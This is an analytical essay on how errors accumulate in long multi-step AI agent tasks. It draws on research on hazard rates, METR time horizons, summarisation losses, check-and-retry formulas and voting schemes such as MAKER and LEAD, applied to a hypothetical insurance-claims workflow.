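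A model can also carry a wrong value forward without making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model a 400-step bookkeeping task with reasoning switched off. Part of the task was to raise a counter by one at each step. The model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps. But when Serval replaced one value with a number 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the correct value before each message corrected the counter within two steps.

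Serval also measured a true hazard rate for another part of the task, recognising records that had appeared before. The rate rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But the second half was harder because some repeated records had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model's miss rate for repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier did not rise as the task went on.

Newer models also carry wrong values forward. In the data-analysis tasks of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), errors specific to long tasks account for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The most common of these errors are wrong intermediate results that spread to later turns.

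### Mittal's decay curves

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, in 10,664 runs. In three of the four tasks, the model kept track of account balances, followed a variable or applied edits to a short string. In the fourth, an agent used tool calls to follow a chain of links. For 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric curve, in which the same share of surviving runs fails at every step.

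Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard rate. But these averages include steps that came after a mistake, so they are not hazard rates. They can fall even if the hazard rate is constant, as the geometric curve requires. In the second version of the claims process, for example, the hazard rate stays at 5% while the success rate over all claims falls from 95% at step 1 to 82% at step 10.

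A geometric curve can also stop fitting the results just beyond the tested lengths. In the link-following task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. If its failure rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

Mittal's forecast for longer tasks is misleading. It starts from an average success rate of 0.61 per step and gives a 42% chance of completing eight steps, 36% for 15, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and at 100 steps the chance is practically zero.

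The published figures make sense as an average of separate forecasts for different combinations of model and task. Suppose 24% of the combinations never fail, 22% succeed 96% of the time at each step, 10% succeed 80% of the time and 44% succeed 18% of the time. The average rate is then 0.61, and the average of the separate forecasts is 42% at eight steps, 36% at 15, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. This mix is invented and others would fit too, but any mix that reaches 24% at 100 steps needs a group with almost no errors. The 24% therefore roughly measures the share of combinations in which the task was too easy for the model to fail, not the chance that a typical agent finishes 100 steps.

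Mittal also shortened the history in some runs, so the model saw only the current state and the most recent turns. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer. Each doubling of length multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the full history. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that a Gemma 3 model lasted longer when it saw only a few recent turns. In their task, the model needs only the last total. Cutting the history removes old mistakes, but it can also remove information the model still needs.

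In a fixed workflow, programmers make this choice when they write the code. Step 7 of the claims program might receive the email, the claim type, the receipt data and the policy wording, but none of the working from earlier steps. Programmers can shorten an agent's history too, but it is harder to predict which facts the agent will need.

### What gets lost between steps

Passing on only a short result is also risky, because it may leave out something a later step needs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this with documents from 100 large American companies: 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4 mini cut each document to between 4% and 5% of its length. A second model was then given either the summary or the original and rated the company bearish, neutral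 or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

A model may judge the same document differently on a second reading, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often this happens. The table shows the share of judgements that differed from the original, averaged over two small judging models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the judging model read | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
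| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Plain summaries changed the judgement more than four times as often as rereading did. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong judgement, and the count includes moves to or from neutral. But when Lee and colleagues tried plain summaries in a commercial forecasting product, its forecasts of share returns were worse than with the full documents.

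A summary could change the judgement without containing anything false. The summaries of filings kept the headline results but dropped many of the caveats and comparisons, which fell from 25% of the facts to 9%. When Lee and colleagues put the missing caveats and comparisons back into summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19% of cases.

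Step 5 of the claims process could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one of the traveller's receipts has a note that the airline has already refunded 80 euros, and the policy covers only costs that nobody else has refunded. Step 5 returns the dates and amounts, as its instructions require, and step 7 never receives the note. The insurer pays 130 euros instead of 50. Each step would pass its own test, so multiplying the steps' measured success rates would miss this mistake. An agent that had read the receipt would at least have the note in its history.

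When one agent takes over from another, the designer also has to decide whether to mention earlier mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents after they had stored a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The new agent got 50% of the next few values right with the unedited history, and 66% when a note named the mistake and gave the correct value. A note that only pointed out the mistake had no clear effect. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the first agent storing the correct value, the share fell to 44%. The wrong value was still in storage, and the new agent had no sign of it. A record of a mistake can therefore be useful to the agent that takes over.

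In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the message that an agent receives after it writes to a database. In tasks where the agent had added an entry but the history contained a false failure message, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the message was true. An agent that made this mistake at step 10 of the claims process would pay the traveller twice, unless the payment tool checked for an earlier payment on the same claim.

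## How success falls as tasks get longer

The running-sum and bookkeeping experiments scored a model at every step. For realistic tasks, researchers know how long the task takes a person and whether the agent finished it, but usually not where a failed run went wrong. Much of this evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Several people have used its data to study whether an agent's hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task.

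### METR's time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. It does not measure how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. Others take a full working day, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each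 agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each agent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives 50%. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic, because it has the S shape of a logistic curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

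$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In March 2025, the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated the time horizon of the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

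An insurer would want a success rate well above 50%, and horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap has been wider for at least one later model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
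| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | roughly 10 |

The GPT-5 figures come from METR by way of a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions, which also shows that part of the widening comes from the curve itself. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The log-logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better.

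The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, which is wide because METR's tasks at that time included few very long ones. Measurements of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

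Time horizons have not been measured reliably at success rates above 80%. Kwa and colleagues could not estimate a 95% horizon with any confidence. METR explains on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Any figure for 99% is therefore an extrapolation that depends on the assumed curve.

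### Ord's half-life

Ord proposed the simplest such curve in 2025. He treated METR's results as survival data, as if a two-hour task were a one-hour task with another hour of work after it, and assumed a constant hazard rate for every minute of human time. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

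If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is $\ln p/\ln 0.5$ times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At one doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the delay is less than two years.

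The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across AI models, the 50% horizon is consistently four to six times the 80% horizon, rather than the predicted three times, so success seems to fall more gradually around the 50% point than a constant hazard allows.

People departed more clearly from the constant-hazard model. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard would have cut their success rate to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

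### Hamilton's curve and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and living things fail:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If $\kappa$ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. When $\kappa$ is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

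Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had a shape of about 0.37. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human one. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" after all.

A lower shape is not simply better or worse. For three workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives:

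| Shape | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 8.7 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |
| 0.37 | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 31% |

A worker with a lower shape does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. A 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds is hard to take literally, since nobody can read a task's instructions in that time. It shows how far the curve extends beyond anything METR measured.

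It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve is the right one. It fitted better than METR's log-logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. The two curves are almost the same between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies. But Ord notes that at 99%, the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that if failure rates on easy tasks are around 0.01%, telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR's suite had about 230.

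Hamilton also notes that tasks in METR's suite that take people longer tend to be harder, so the curves show the combined effect of length and difficulty. Adding more tasks would not remove this problem.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

In the earlier invented mix of claims, 90% are easy and 10% are hard. The hazard stays constant within each claim, at 1% per step for an easy claim and 41% for a hard one.

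To an analyst who cannot tell the two kinds of claims apart, the hazard seems to fall by four-fifths. Of the claims still free of mistakes, 5% fail at step 1, 1.6% at step 5, and 1.0% at step 10. The rate falls only because nearly all the hard claims have failed by step 10, leaving mostly easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mix could account for all of the apparent fall in METR's data. Whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less, some mix of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly METR's log-logistic curve. This condition holds if the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. The ratios of four to six from 2025 meet it, and so does the ratio for Opus 4.6. A mix of constant hazards can also produce any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1, which covers every model that Hamilton fitted.

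Zhao adds that if tasks differ enough in difficulty, the same curves can arise even when the hazard rises within every task. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the true shape within a task is at least 0.6. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote, but his later change of mind relied on the fitted shapes being below 1 for every model, which a mix of tasks would also produce.

Which explanation is right matters in practice. If the hazard falls during a task, an agent that has worked correctly for an hour can be trusted more than one that has just started, and cutting the task into short pieces might return the agent to its riskiest stage each time it restarts. If the tasks only differ in difficulty, an hour without failure suggests that the task was easy, and restarting does not add this risk.

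### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times gives some information about how much the chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks when it tries each one once. If every task has a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

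METR's results lie in between. On tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was in this range, but its chance of success on most of these tasks was far from 50%.

Zhao shows how to get from such repeated runs to the shape of the hazard. Two separate runs of a one-hour task put the agent through two first hours. If the hazard is constant, that is exactly as risky as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, a second hour is riskier than another first hour, so two short runs are only as risky as a single run of somewhat less than two hours. If the hazard falls, they match a single run of more than two hours. In general,

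$$P(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ succeed}) = P(\text{one run of length } 2^{1/k}\,t \text{ succeeds})$$

where $k$ is the shape within a task. With a shape of 2, two one-hour runs are as risky as one run of an hour and 25 minutes. With a shape of 0.5, they are as risky as one run of four hours.

Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses, but some signs of a rising one. In the older of METR's two data releases, the estimates for all five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, this held for three of the five models for which Zhao could make the same comparison. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

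### Whether a long task starts like a short one

All these calculations treat the first hour of a two-hour task as if it were a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. It could easily be wrong, because a longer task may come with more files to read or more complicated instructions, and so be harder from the first minute. Success would then drop faster with length, just as it would if the hazard rose during each task.

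METR's data can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because each task has only one length and METR scores only the end result. Zhao proves that no other statistical method can distinguish between them when the results are consistent with both. Doing so requires an experiment in which the same steps appear in a short task and in a long one.

Zhao built a task out of simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other, and every result is between 0 and 9. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao gave 100 problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched on, and ran each version eight times.

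The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step version. It did better with the short version on 65 problems and worse on 17. Three further experiments with new problems also found lower accuracy on the shared steps when the task was longer. In one of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

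For Qwen3-8B, the extra failures in the longer task were concentrated late in the steps that both versions shared. With the developers' recommended settings, doubling the task from 24 to 48 steps made no difference to the first six steps. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% failed between steps 19 and 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked only for the first 24 results. In this experiment, accuracy on the shared steps was 9.5 points lower in the long version than in the short one. Longer lists alone lowered it by 11.5 points, but the extra instruction appeared to help slightly, offsetting part of the drop. Asking for more steps made little difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the input, far fewer than researchers usually test when looking for such effects.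 But the model also wrote 1.4 times as much when it had longer lists, so the errors may have come from its longer working rather than from trouble finding the right entry.

Longer lists accounted for about half of GPT-OSS-20B's loss, or 16.9 points. The model lost another 11.4 points when asked for more steps, though some of those runs returned no readable answer.

Sinha and colleagues found that a longer history lowers accuracy even when everything in it is correct. Zhao's result extends this to material the model has not needed yet, such as a list entry for step 40, which can lower accuracy at step 20.

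Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The failure rate returned to that of a short task. A fixed workflow already divides work in this way, but the benefit depends on passing on a correct value, which Zhao supplied in this experiment.

The evidence shows that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails in METR's tasks or for the strongest current models. Both models tested are small and open, and the task is artificial, with no tools and no choice about what to do next.

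### What the curves are worth to a designer

Suppose a new clerk takes 20 minutes to settle one claim, and the insurer is considering an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Both the 20 minutes and the similarity of claims to METR's tasks are assumptions. With a constant hazard, the agent would get about nine claims in 1,000 wrong. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives 48. A log-logistic curve on which the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, gives 66. The number of customers who receive a wrong decision therefore varies sevenfold across the three curves, even though all of them have the same 50% horizon.

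A year's claims are many short tasks rather than one long task. METR would similarly count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. One wrong payment doesn't affect the next, so the horizon applies to the length of a single claim.

Even that length is hard to state, because it depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict. A designer who timed an experienced clerk would therefore underestimate the task's length on METR's scale and expect too much of the agent.

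For short tasks, the time a human needs also predicts little about difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and that going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If this held for claims, shortening the process from 20 minutes to five would do little by itself to raise the insurer's success rate.

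The largest unknown is how far results on software tasks apply to other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google report for research work inside their companies. Naam's estimates for the same models on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a general index of model ability, not from METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

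The curves can still help the insurer decide when to test agents again. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so an agent's failure a year ago is poor evidence of what the current one can do. But to estimate how often an agent will settle claims correctly, the insurer has to run it on claims. Running the agent several times on each of a few hundred old claims would show whether the failures are spread across all of them or concentrated in a few kinds, which the insurer could then send to a clerk. Zhao recommends that testers also record whether a run is still correct at a fixed point along the way, such as when step 5 of the ten-step workflow returns its figures. An agent may read the receipts first or last, so its tester would have to look for the same figures somewhere in each trace.

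## How checks, retries and votes stop errors from accumulating

In the claims workflow so far, every model output goes on to the next step, right or wrong. The programmer could instead put a check after each of the model's steps and have the model redo whatever the check rejects. Only errors that get past the checks would then accumulate. The fourth premise of the compounding argument, that errors go unrepaired, would no longer hold.

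### The check-and-retry formula

A check has a *catch rate* $d$, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, and a *false alarm rate* $f$, the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. If the model gets a step right with probability $p$, the check accepts a correct output on a given attempt with probability $p(1-f)$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$. In all other cases the model tries again. As long as every attempt has the same chances, it doesn't matter how many attempts a claim needs, and the chance that an accepted output is right is

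$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Assume the insurer's checks catch 80% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of correct ones, and that the model is right 95% of the time, as before. Out of 1,000 first attempts, the checks accept an average of 902.5 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, and send back the other 87.5. An accepted output is therefore right 98.9% of the time. Over the model's five steps, the share of correct claims rises from 77.4% to 94.6%. Each step takes about 1.1 attempts on average, so the model does roughly 10% more work, not counting the checks.

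Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, a design for a program that wraps checks and votes around any model, writes the same result in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the check} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

The odds that a step is right start at 19 to 1. Passing the check multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, to about 90 to 1. This factor depends much more on the catch rate than on the false alarm rate. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% doubles it, while eliminating false alarms only raises it from 4.75 to 5. False alarms mostly waste time and money. A check that rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a factor of 1, so passing it doesn't change the odds, however strict the check is.

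A second check with the same rates multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 429 to 1, if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. In Aksu's simulation, a model that was right only 55% of the time reached 98% with two checks and 99.9% with four. But the simulated checks err as the formula assumes, and real checks may not.

### When a retry repeats the mistake

The formula also assumes that, after a rejected first attempt, the model still has a 95% chance of being right on its second. This fails if the model has *correlated errors*, meaning that a second attempt often repeats the first mistake. In the extreme case, the model always gets the same 50 claims out of 1,000 wrong and the other 950 right.

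If the check is code that always gives the same verdict on the same output, it accepts 902.5 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, as before. It rejects the other 87.5 no matter how often the model tries. The accepted outputs are still 98.9% correct, but a clerk has to settle the rejected ones.

If the check is a model whose verdict varies, a wrong output that repeats on every retry has another 20% chance of passing each time. With no limit on retries, all 50 wrong outputs eventually pass, and the step is right 95% of the time, the same as with no check. If only half of the errors repeat, the step is right 97.0% of the time, and 85.7% of claims get through all five steps without a mistake. The program should therefore stop retrying after a few attempts and send the claim to a clerk.

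Models often repeat their mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each of 1,171 problems, with and without reasoning, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For the smaller model on open-ended mathematics, wrong answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. On science questions with four options, the rates were 65% and 77%, compared with 33% if wrong options were picked at random. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons.

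Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore needs fewer retries, but its remaining mistakes are harder to spot by asking again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 further attempts all give the same wrong answer. A program that looks for disagreement between attempts cannot find such an error.

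### How MAKER completed a million steps

A program can also correct errors without any check, by asking the same question several times and taking a vote among the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built on this idea. MAKER makes a separate model call for every step and includes only the information that step needs. It repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, discarding very long or badly formatted answers before counting.

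To work out how reliable this is, suppose that only two answers compete, the right one with probability $p$ and a single wrong one with probability $1-p$. Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, since several different wrong answers would split the vote. If $k$ is 3, the right answer might win by three votes to none, four to one, five to two and so on. Every sequence of votes in which it wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^3$ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also holds for the totals. In general,

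$$\frac{P(\text{right answer wins})}{P(\text{wrong answer wins})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

For a task of $s$ steps with a separate vote on each, the chance of a perfect run is then

$$P(\text{perfect run}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies this to 1,048,575 steps with a success rate of 99% per answer.

| Lead required ($k$) | Votes per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
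|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1.0 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote adds about one model call per step and makes errors 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long would therefore only need a lead one vote larger. The product rule still applies, but the success rate per step is now so high that the product stays close to 1 even over a million steps.

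Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. In earlier tests the model erred on 0.22% of steps, so without voting it would have had a 50% chance of completing only about 315 steps without a mistake. With voting, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of a perfect run, and the run was perfect. A single success is consistent with that figure, but it would also not be very surprising with a true chance of 50%.

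*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* includes a table of costs projected before the run, which lists $3,500 for this setup. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer mistakes, but its projected cost was $9,400. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of steps wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 12 votes, at a projected cost of $71,200.

### What voting depends on

MAKER's errors were not fully independent. If errors had been equally likely at every step, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened far more often when their program tried to repair badly formatted answers, and less often when it discarded those answers. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers.

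Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The top disk on one peg was disk 2, but in some answers the model read the list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top. It then moved disk 13 onto the smaller disk 2, which the rules forbid. These wrong answers wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes and helped the right answer win. The program already rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. If it had also rejected positions with a disk on top of a smaller one, it would have caught this error without a vote.

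Voting also works only if the steps are known. Each call received the puzzle's strategy and the current position of the disks, and Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the experiment, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real work has irregular step boundaries that someone has to infer. Meyerson and colleagues did let a model decide how to split up a problem and vote on the splits, but only to multiply five- or six-digit numbers.

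The insurer has already divided its process into steps, so it meets this condition. But the program can only count votes for answers that match. Voting therefore works for claim types at step 3 and yes-or-no judgements at step 7, but not for the letters at step 9, because no two will be the same.

For voting to help, the right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. Such cases can go unnoticed in an average success rate. If every claim had a 95% chance of success at step 7, requiring a lead of two votes would raise it to 99.7%. In the earlier mix of 90% easy and 10% hard claims, the same rule raises the average only from 95% to 96.7%, because the easy claims have little room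 to improve and the hard ones gain little from voting.

### When one hard step blocks the whole task

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on a puzzle whose steps vary much more in difficulty. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes 195 moves. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current board, and had to return one move and the new board. The table shows the share of runs that solved the puzzle.

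| Model and checkers per side | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers but never with 15, even though the 15-checker version is shorter. The models got most steps right nearly every time, but GPT-5.2 got a few steps in the 15-checker version wrong more than half the time. On those steps, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

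Once a wrong board wins the vote, the next call receives it with no sign that it is wrong. Isolating the steps protects the model from self-conditioning, but it also removes the evidence of the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*.

LEAD restores some of that evidence. The program first asks for the next step several times in isolation and accepts the answer if all the attempts agree. If they don't, the model works out eight steps at a time, starting from both the current board and the previous one, because a hard step is sometimes easier to get right from an earlier position. The program discards any sequence that conflicts with the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next step. With o4-mini and a board of 13 checkers, LEAD used about five times as many tokens as voting. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers, it used about 20 times as many. LEAD also accepts a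 wrong answer if all the first attempts agree on it.

The models typically made simple mistakes. In a long block of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to drop one, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé allowed no tools because they wanted to test the models alone. In practice, a program could count the squares on the board and reject any answer of the wrong length. If a model miscounts 60% of the time, retrying with a check that catches every miscount gets the step right after 2.5 attempts on average, whereas voting would make errors more likely.

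### Asking a different model

In Checkers Jumping, two models mostly struggled with different steps, so combining several models might help. On questions of knowledge and judgement, however, models fail together more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that when two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than chance would predict. The overlap is larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

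When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice law questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but counting votes does not show which model is right.

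The number of independent votes in a panel can be estimated from the average correlation $\varphi$ between the errors of its members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

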